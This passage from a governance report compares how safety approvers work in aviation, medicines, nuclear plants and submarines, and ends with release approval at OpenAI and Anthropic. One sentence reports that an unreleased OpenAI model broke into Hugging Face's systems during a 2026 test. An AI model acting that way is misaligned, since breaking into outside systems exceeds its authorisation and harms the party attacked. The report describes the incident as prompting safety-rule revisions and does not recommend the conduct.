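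The case shows that the liability is real but may come too late. The threat of losing a license prevents an accident only if the engineer thinks of it before sealing the plans.

Many states don't require a seal from engineers who work on their employer's products, so a manufacturer can design an airliner without one. Massachusetts had a similar exemption for gas utilities. In September 2018, a badly planned pipe replacement there sent high-pressure gas into homes, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans, and before the end of the year the state began to require a seal for such work.

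### The Qualified Person

Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires every manufacturer to always have at least one Qualified Person available. This person normally needs a university degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related science and two years of practical experience in making medicines. The company chooses the person but must tell the regulator who it is, and must notify the regulator immediately if it replaces them unexpectedly.

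Under Article 51 of the directive, the Qualified Person must ensure that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorization (the regulator's approval to sell it). A batch from outside the EU generally must be retested in the EU, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years.

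Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets the Qualified Person rely on other people's checks, including those of a Qualified Person at another site, but requires them to understand the steps being certified. Nobody may move a batch into saleable stock before certification. The company that holds the marketing authorization is still ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy.

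The annex also limits the Qualified Person's discretion to a small power to grant waivers, in the sense used earlier, for the process and none for the finished product's specifications. If the authorization requires each tablet to contain 95 to 105 percent of the stated dose and tests on a batch find 94 percent, the Qualified Person cannot certify it, even if everyone is sure the difference is harmless. If the tablets pass every test but a dryer unexpectedly ran a few degrees too hot, the Qualified Person may certify the batch after an investigation into the cause and the possible effects.

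Certifying a batch is a narrower job than approving a design. The regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, so the Qualified Person only has to decide whether a batch matches what the regulator approved. If the approved specification misses a hazard, certification may miss it too. In 2018, European regulators learned that valsartan, a blood pressure drug, from a Chinese supplier contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The NDMA had formed in a manufacturing process that the supplier introduced in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified batches for years because the required tests did not cover NDMA.

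### What Boeing's delegated staff knew about MCAS

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the airplane's larger engines changed how it handled. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

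Members of Boeing's unit had come across the main hazards years earlier. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified four unit members who knew of this result, and found no evidence that any told the FAA.

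In 2015, a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a member also questioned repeated MCAS activations after a test pilot had trouble countering them. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that there was "No real requirement violation", and neither concern reached the FAA.

No specific rule required these members to pass on their concerns. They had to decide whether the design met the requirements, and a design can meet them and still be dangerous. But one member knew in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the airplane's two sensors did not work on most of the MAX fleet, and kept quiet even though this was a clear departure from the approved design.

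A unit member also agreed to a plan by Boeing employees to play down MCAS. In 2013, the employees worried that presenting the software as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence but objected to how the company had described it.

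Some important information reached the FAA, but not the people who needed it. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. FAA test pilots learned of the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell other offices. Boeing did not notify the FAA office that oversaw its unit. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked another FAA office to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and that office agreed without knowing about the redesign.

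Unit members also had limited contact with the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers were intermediaries between them and the agency's specialists, partly so that the specialists would get fewer questions. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 unit members.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the members of its unit. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show that pressure changed any particular finding. But because almost a third of respondents feared consequences, the FAA could not assume that a lack of complaints from the unit meant there were no problems. Two senior managers on the MAX program knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

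The FAA's own employees felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in 2020, 56 percent of respondents from the agency's aircraft certification service said external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the wider safety organization responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. But the committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including on the 737 MAX's rudder cables. If the FAA had returned every approval to its own employees, they would therefore still have faced pressure from Boeing.

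The FAA at first kept the job of reviewing the safety documents for MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but later delegated it to Boeing. An international team that reviewed the certification for the FAA believed that fully informed agency engineers would probably have called for a special review of the software, and that this would likely have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

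### Protections since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's delegated work, and allowed the FAA to fine the supervisor personally.

The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines two kinds of interference. One is "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was intended to influence the member improperly. The other is giving a member duties that conflict with the delegated work. A manager who quietly passes over a stubborn member for promotion may be hard to punish under either definition.

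A member must report interference to a designated office at the company. That office investigates and then sends the FAA the report and its results, so the company investigates itself before the regulator learns of the problem.

Other parts of the act address how MCAS passed certification. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a design unit. Airliner manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA also cannot delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

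The FAA's expert panel then examined how well Boeing's unit was working, drawing on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Boeing had moved the unit's management away from its design engineers and business units, and had appointed an ombudsperson to advise members. The panel thought these changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for.

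Some of the reorganization changed mainly the formal structure, and several engineers still reported to their old supervisors. A member's company supervisor, who had authority over the member's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the member's delegated work. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing provided none. FAA employees also described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either.

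The panel made 53 recommendations. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all of them and said it was tracking their completion (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. That September, it proposed $3.1 million in penalties for violations around the time of the January 2024 door-plug accident. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet a delivery schedule, even though the member had decided the airplane did not comply. If the allegation is right, the law did not end the pressure, though the regulator found out about it in this case.

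Later that month, the FAA again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which declare individual airplanes fit to fly, for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternating weeks, and the agency said this would free its inspectors to watch more of the production process. The ban on interference was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

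### How much protection each approver has

| | FAA unit member | Licensed engineer | Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Company selects; FAA approves new design-unit members | State board licenses; employer or client hires | Company selects from people who meet the legal qualifications and names them to the regulator |
| Removal | Company can reassign the member; FAA can withdraw authority | Employer can dismiss; only the board can revoke the license | Company can replace the person; national authorities may be able to suspend them |
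| Personal liability | Mainly loss of delegated authority | Loss of license and possible negligence claims | Depends on national law; may include professional discipline |
| Access to the regulator | Can contact the FAA, but interference reports go through the company | Can go to local officials or the licensing board | Inspectors can examine the register and question the person |
| Standard applied | Federal airworthiness regulations | Building codes and the profession's standard of care | Marketing authorization and good manufacturing practice |

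An employer has more influence over a unit member than over an engineer or a Qualified Person, because the unit member's authority comes from a position in that company's unit and ends with the job. A fired engineer keeps the license and can take it to another employer, and a Qualified Person's training and experience remain useful elsewhere.

The FAA's older system was closer to licensing in this respect. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the FAA's earlier appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the agency would have made. The engineer believed that this check had disappeared.

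Employers choose the approver in all three arrangements, much as managers at AI developers appoint the bodies that advise on releases. In engineering and medicine, employers must choose someone with qualifications set by an outside body, though a company can still look for an agreeable Qualified Person.

A clear standard may protect an approver as much as the law does. A Qualified Person with a failed test result can point to a number, so nobody needs to debate their judgment. Boeing's unit members had a harder task when they questioned MCAS, because they were worried about a new system but had no clear violation to cite. But a clear standard can also narrow what people look for, as it did with valsartan.

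### The case for and against delegation

The FAA would find it hard to certify aircraft without delegating work to manufacturers. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the FAA did this work itself, its engineers would need to learn each design from outside the company, and the agency already has trouble hiring and keeping experienced staff.

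Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. The FAA has delegated certification work for over half a century, so this record is at least some evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence about the company-run units, which were fully in place only from 2009, and it excludes the two MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

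The MCAS case offers some support for using insiders. More than two years before the first crash, Boeing's unit members raised the right questions about the single sensor and the repeated activations. An outside inspector who knew less about the airplane might not have thought to ask them.

The first argument against delegation is the employer's financial interest. In 2017, three unions representing FAA staff argued that it went against human nature to expect a profit-making company to always make the right findings. They also objected to a plan to move FAA engineers from early reviews to later audits, which may find a dangerous design only after many of the airplanes are carrying passengers. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of these company units often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

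Delegation may also weaken the regulator's ability to check the work. FAA engineers who see fewer designs have fewer chances to gain experience, so they find it harder to challenge a company's specialists. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

A regulator can reduce these risks by delegating only settled questions, such as whether a bracket of a familiar type is strong enough. New features are harder because they need the most independent scrutiny, but the people who understand them best usually work for the manufacturer. The FAA could decide on these features itself and still use the insiders' knowledge, but it would need to hear their doubts as well as their findings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called for more ways for unit members to raise concerns with the FAA, including concerns about designs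 that break no rule.

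## How quality audits are routed

A Qualified Person or a member of Boeing's delegated unit seldom watches the work they approve. They rely on other people's records, so they may certify a bad product in good faith if someone signed for an inspection that never happened. Quality assurance, the planned checks that people followed the requirements and procedures, exists partly to protect the approver from this.

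An audit is one of those checks. The auditor compares a sample of the work with the required process, but does not decide whether the product should ship. If the work departs from the process, the auditor records the failure as an audit finding, with an owner and conditions for closing it. An approver can use the findings to judge how far to trust the evidence. An audit reveals little about whether the requirements were right, so it could easily have missed the NDMA in valsartan.

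A finding does nothing until somebody acts on it, so it matters who receives it and who can make it go away.

### The US nuclear rule

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 is the US rule on quality assurance for nuclear power plants. It dates from 1970 and has 18 criteria, which apply to work on safety-related equipment. A company applying to operate a plant must describe how its quality assurance program will satisfy them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. Four of the criteria matter most for audits.

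Criterion I, on organization, requires that quality staff have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", a phrase that NRC (2009) training slides highlight. The criterion does not name the level. One company might have its quality manager report to the head of the plant and another to a vice president at headquarters, and both could argue that the independence is sufficient. Whatever the structure, quality staff must have direct access to the managers they need.

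Under Criterion III, someone other than the original designer must verify a design. The checker can review it, repeat the calculation by another method, or have a prototype tested under the worst conditions the design allows for. The checker may work for the same organization as the designer. The requirement guarantees that a second person checks the design, but a checker who only reads the designer's calculations has no independent evidence.

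Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires the company to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", such as a defective part or a skipped step. If the condition is "significant", the company must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report all this to "appropriate levels of management".

Criterion XVIII requires trained people with no direct responsibility for an area to audit it periodically, using written procedures or checklists. The company must document the results, and "management having responsibility in the area audited" must review them. Auditors must audit deficient areas again where necessary.

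Appendix B requires only the manager of the audited area to see the results. The company does not have to send every audit report to its chief executive, its board or the NRC, though companies commonly copy senior managers. Sending the results to the area's manager makes sense because that person can usually fix problems there fastest, but the same manager also has the most to lose from the findings.

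Serious problems have a second route under a separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 21. A company must evaluate any deviation that could create a substantial safety hazard, normally within 60 days of discovering it. If the evaluation confirms a reportable defect, a director or responsible officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning of it. NRC inspectors stationed at operating plants can also read the plants' findings directly.

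Having such a program on paper did not guarantee good work. An NRC study for Congress concluded that management was the root cause of major quality problems at nuclear construction sites. Some utilities had failed or been unable to run a system that controlled the whole project, partly because their teams had never built a nuclear plant. In 1982, the NRC halted safety-related construction at Zimmer, a nearly finished plant in Ohio, because of quality failures, and the owners eventually converted it to burn coal.

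### One finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose an auditor at a nuclear plant reads 20 maintenance records for the emergency cooling pumps and finds that in three of the jobs, mechanics tightened bolts with a torque wrench whose calibration had expired. The wrench may have been accurate, but nobody can be sure the bolts are tight enough. Appendix B leaves the detailed procedure for handling such a finding to the company, but at a typical plant it might go as follows.

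The auditor drafts a finding and the lead auditor reviews it. The lead auditor can downgrade it to an "observation", which needs no formal response. The finding could also disappear before anyone drafts it. A maintenance supervisor might have the miscalibrated wrench recalibrated that afternoon and persuade the auditor that there is nothing left to report. Nobody would then ask how mechanics came to use a miscalibrated wrench.

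The maintenance manager sees the draft next and can contest the facts, which is useful because the manager may have a calibration certificate that the auditor missed. The manager might also accept the finding but try to limit it to those three jobs, although three in a sample of 20 suggests there are more among the jobs the auditor did not read.

The finding then goes into the plant's corrective action system. A licensed operator on shift decides whether the pumps would still work in an emergency. A screening committee, usually made up of managers from several departments, decides how serious the finding is. If the committee grades it as significant, Criterion XVI requires the plant to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Otherwise, maintenance only has to correct the problem. A committee can use a low grade to avoid an investigation while leaving the finding on record, because the grade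 looks like routine judgment. Low grades usually are routine, since a plant can log thousands of problems a year and could not investigate the cause of each one.

Suppose the committee grades the finding as significant, so the maintenance manager becomes its owner and must explain the cause. The tool room's software lets mechanics check out tools whose calibration has expired. Changing the software would take six months, while an email reminding mechanics to read the calibration sticker would take five minutes. If the manager records the cause as inattention, the email looks like an adequate remedy. The manager can also keep asking for more time.

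To close the finding, the manager presents evidence that the work is complete. A reviewer from the quality department verifies the evidence and can refuse it, but may accept a request for new software as proof. If a budget committee cancels that request a year later, the finding will still be closed in the records. A better condition for closure would be a result, such as auditors finding no expired tools in a sample of 50 jobs six months later.

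The maintenance manager can never close the finding alone, but supplies most of the facts and has to keep working with the same quality staff afterward. An auditor who thinks the outcome is wrong can go to the quality manager, then to executives above the plant. The auditor can also contact the NRC, whose rules forbid the company to retaliate.

### Submarines, medicines and company accounts

The Navy audits SUBSAFE work in two ways, both outside the program managers' control. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. Auditors check a sample of the work records and inspect some of the installed equipment. Before approving sea trials, the Navy considers their findings and how the shipyard resolved them. A functional audit covers an organization, such as a shipyard, and tests whether its procedures and habits are likely to produce compliant work.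 Leveson describes audit teams that include people from other facilities in the program. Headquarters must also undergo audits.

A shipyard manager therefore cannot keep a SUBSAFE finding within the yard, and an unresolved finding can keep a submarine in port. But auditors who check records need those records to be honest. From 1985 to 2017, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests for more than 240 batches of steel used in castings for Navy submarines. She was caught only after a colleague noticed altered test cards. The Navy could have found the fraud earlier by testing samples of the steel, which would have been independent evidence in the earlier sense.

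At US drug makers, 21 CFR 211.22 gives a quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products, as well as any procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality. Unlike a nuclear auditor, the unit can act without persuading a manager. It also reviews the production records of every batch, not just a sample. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate that batch and any others that might have the same problem, including those already shipped.

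Unlike the EU's Qualified Person, the American unit is a department, so responsibility is spread among more people. Its members need suitable training and experience but no license. The unit also approves the procedures it later checks people against, so it may be slow to notice a bad one. Many companies audit their quality systems separately for this reason. The Food and Drug Administration's policy is not to request those audit reports during routine inspections, because companies might write less candid ones if they expected a regulator to read them.

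Corporate internal audit cannot reject anything, but it has the best access to the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Its head usually reports to the board's audit committee on budget and the content of the work, and to an executive on daily administration. Under the profession's standards, a head of internal audit who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board.

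Reporting directly to the board's audit committee worked at the telecommunications company WorldCom in 2002. Internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper discovered that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. The chief financial officer, who supervised Cooper and had directed the fraud, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the committee's chairman instead, and within weeks the company had fired the chief financial officer and disclosed the fraud.

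A safety finding might not get as far as a financial one, because audit committees mostly oversee accounts. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee focused on financial risk. A Delaware judge let the main claims proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million.

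| Route | Who checks | Who receives the result | What an open finding holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant audit | People with no direct responsibility for the area | The manager of the area; the regulator can read the records | Nothing automatically, unless equipment may not work |
| SUBSAFE audit | Teams from outside the audited yard | The yard and Navy headquarters | Possibly the submarine's certification |
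| Drug quality unit | The unit's own staff | The unit, which decides for itself | Release of the batch |
| Corporate internal audit | Employees with access to the audit committee | Managers and the audit committee | Nothing automatically |

### What each recipient can do with a finding

The response to the torque wrench finding would depend on who received it. The maintenance manager could have mechanics recheck the bolts the next day, and would know which pumps to prioritize. But if nobody else received the finding, the manager could decide that the email was enough.

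The chief executive could pay for the software and overrule a stalling maintenance department. But the chief executive also has to keep the plant running, and would probably see the finding as one line in a monthly summary that someone else wrote.

A board of directors can replace the chief executive or hire outside investigators, but it meets only several times a year and depends on executives to explain what it reads. Reviewing a finding about a single wrench would waste its time. It would do better to review five years of findings about expired tools, provided someone had noticed that the findings were related.

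The regulator can impose a fine or stop work even if everyone at the company disagrees. It may also learn less, because people who fear a penalty have a reason not to put their doubts in writing.

A company can send a finding to all four recipients, but it cannot expect anyone to read thousands of them. It needs a threshold for which ones to send, so the people who grade the findings largely determine who hears about them.

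### The missing record at Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed through about 14,800 feet. The plug filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that four bolts securing the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how this happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

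The fuselage arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with the bolts in place. On September 1, 2023, Boeing workers found five faulty rivets beside the plug and recorded them. Five days later, a Spirit contractor signed off the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had just painted over them. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing rejected that too. Boeing's managers escalated the delay twice. So far, quality assurance was working much as it should, because the defect was on record and nobody could close that record without Boeing's agreement.

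To reach the rivets, someone had to open the plug, which meant removing the four bolts. Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this, which would have listed the steps for putting the plug back and required a quality inspector to check the result. On September 17, a manager's discussion of the job led to a note in an internal message tracker: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first."

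Nobody wrote one. The only member of the door team with real experience of opening these plugs was on leave when someone opened this one the next day. Someone closed it on the evening of September 19, when no door team members were on duty. A photograph workers texted each other that evening shows the plug shut with at least three of the bolts missing. The NTSB never established who opened or closed it.

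On September 20, a quality inspector gave the final signature for the work order that included the rivets. She told investigators that she checked that people had signed off all the steps for the rivet repair, but did not look at the airplane for this. All those steps had been signed, but there was no step to sign for the missing bolts because there was no removal record.

Many audits would have missed the problem because of the same gap. An auditor who sampled removal records could have found errors in them, but not a removal that nobody had recorded. The messages about opening the plug were in the tracker, which Boeing did not treat as a production record. To find the unrecorded removal, an auditor would have had to start from the tracker or the airplane and look for the missing paperwork.

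### Ten years of findings

Boeing already knew that its workers had trouble with removal records. The instruction for these records was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required one. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, partly in response to audits.

Findings had also reached every level that might have acted. In November 2021, Boeing's internal auditors on the 737 line reported an unauthorized removal that followed a poor review of work instructions. Auditors found related problems on other production lines in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Employees filed 35 internal reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. From 2018 to 2023, it came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. (The FAA generally forgoes penalties if a company promptly reports its own violation and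 fixes it.)

Under the FAA's production rules, as under Appendix B, a company must report the results of internal audits to the manager responsible for corrective action. Boeing took corrective action by revising the instruction, running workshops and training, and sending alerts to remind workers of the requirements. The FAA accepted each remedy, but the problem kept coming back. These remedies resembled the email about the torque wrench, and Boeing repeated them for a decade. Its vice president of manufacturing for the 787 told investigators that the company had tried to clarify the instruction whenever people failed to follow it, which made it more complex over time.

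In June 2023, Boeing began a formal assessment of the risks from removals. It was still working on this when the plug came off.

The FAA had trouble connecting its findings. In the year to September 2023, it conducted 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the removal instruction. FAA inspectors knew the instruction's history but not how the agency's risk software selected what they should examine. The FAA also normally destroyed its violation records five years after closing a case.

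These numbers do not show how often workers skipped a removal record, because nobody knows how many removals went unrecorded. Boeing later found paperwork for 62 earlier occasions when workers opened or removed a door plug, all with removal records, but a search for paperwork could hardly have found unrecorded removals. After the accident, inspections of the other grounded 737-9s found the four bolts in place. The failure may therefore have been rare for this part, even if removals in general were a persistent problem.

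The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to provide enough training, guidance and oversight for workers to follow the removal process consistently. It listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing cause. It could not determine whether pressure on the production line contributed, because it had interviewed relatively few employees and a work stoppage prevented a wider survey. Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented the removal properly.

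The case suggests that getting a finding to the right person is not enough. Boeing's senior managers and the FAA both knew about the removal instruction, but they had no rule that a finding could be closed only once workers had started following it. The NTSB asked Boeing to evaluate whether its corrective actions work, and asked the FAA to keep its records longer and build a system that can recognize recurring problems.

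### The FAA's audit after the accident

The FAA then audited 737 MAX production for six weeks. In March 2024 it announced that it had found multiple alleged failures to meet quality requirements (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). It gave both companies a summary and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, but did not publish any scores.

The public learned the audit results after The New York Times obtained an internal FAA slide presentation and reported on it in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *FAA Audit of 737 Max production found dozens of issues* (2024). Boeing passed 56 of the FAA's 89 product audits and failed 33, as NBC Connecticut also reported. Spirit passed six of its 13 audits and failed seven.

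Boeing's 37 percent failure rate is the share of audits it failed, not the share of its airplanes that were defective. Each audit covered one aspect of production, and a company can fail one over a serious defect or a minor departure from procedure. But the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, said the problems went beyond paperwork and included how workers managed tools and the order in which they did jobs, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024).

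The FAA had carried out only 53 product audits at Renton in the year to September 2023. It is hard to say how much of the bad result came from worse production and how much from closer inspection. Either way, the regulator could have found many of these problems before the accident. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing production ineffective. The agency was not using data to choose what to audit, and its audits were not comprehensive, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

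The FAA's response to Boeing shows that a large company is likely to notice a production limit more than a fine. Boeing paid the $3.1 million penalty in full in January 2026, though this became public only in September, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA said the amount was the legal maximum. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate inquiry, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business. The FAA had also limited Boeing to 38 MAX airplanes a month until October 2025, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Because Boeing had thousands of airplanes on order, the limit probably cost it much more than the fine.

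In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing issue all airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The two had previously issued them in alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) reported similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months. This is some evidence that Boeing's delegated staff were as strict as the government's, although Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them. It is weaker evidence about hidden defects, which either group could miss at the end of production. On the Alaska Airlines airplane, for example, a sidewall panel already covered the plug when the inspector signed for the rivets.

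## Who approves a release at AI developers

The chief executive of an AI developer, or people the chief executive has chosen, usually decide whether to launch a new model. Developers differ mainly in whether anybody else has to agree. The company's own staff run most of the tests, and any problems found are reported mostly to its own executives. By contrast, the FAA, an outside regulator, could audit Boeing's factory and cap its production after the door-plug accident.

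### From test result to launch at OpenAI

Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI starts with automated tests of a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. Staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached the High or Critical threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

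If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. The group recommends deployment if it is confident the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards, though it tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

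Up to this point, the burden of proof is on the people who want to launch, as it is in SUBSAFE. The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to launch and accepts any residual risk.

Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership also appoints the advisory group's members to renewable one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The appendix lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

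That rule is defensible, because a group that could hold up a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto nobody had given it, and an urgent problem may need a decision within hours. NASA's lines of authority also end with one person. But a NASA program manager cannot accept a risk unless the technical authorities agree, whereas OpenAI's chief executive doesn't need anyone's agreement. An adviser near the end of a one-year term may also hesitate to object to the company's most important product.

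The group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides in ambiguous cases whether the framework covers a model. The second power could matter a great deal, because a developer could present a much stronger model as a minor update. Boeing's employees similarly tried to reduce scrutiny of MCAS by describing it as an addition to an existing system.

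OpenAI has said publicly that it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, because keeping them would then reduce the overall risk by less. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

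Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. Reporting a violation is different from a formal dissent, because an engineer who still thinks the residual risk is too high after the company has followed every step has no violation to report. Boeing's unit members had the same difficulty with MCAS.

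The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee itself could delay a release over safety concerns. In October 2025, during a corporate restructuring, the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's thresholds.

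The committee can stop a launch, but Appendix B does not require the company to wait for the committee before launching. The committee's members are part-time directors who learn about a model largely from the executives they oversee.

### Rules under revision

OpenAI has been revising its rules while using them. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and EU requirements. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said its older framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

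The new document usefully requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, an approval might assume that a model cannot work unattended for more than a few hours. If better tools later let it work for days, the company would have a written reason to reopen the decision. The directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee these risks for models offered in the EU.

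During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted to require during training.

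OpenAI's November 2026 account adds safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. It still relies on the advisory group and the board committee, so the April 2025 framework appears to remain the governing text for launches. Under the November account, however, the company's determinations "may" go to the advisory group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review the reports for every covered deployment. The new wording leaves room for a model to advance without the group seeing it, though it may simply reflect the number of reviews, since a company with three stages and several models could not easily send them all to one committee.

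### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, a release needed the approval of both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff reported to them on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If the two decided to proceed, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release, but they did not need permission from either.

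The Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a technical authority because the job is to apply the policy, not to ship the model. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had ample expertise, but he also had a large financial stake in the company and helped lead the development of its models, so the post lacked the separation that NASA gives its technical authorities.

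The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less directly involved in Anthropic's releases. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers the company chooses. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These powers give the trust better evidence but no vote on each release. If it objected to one, its main recourse would be through the directors, who can replace the chief executive. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

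Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company now publishes risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and a roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026.

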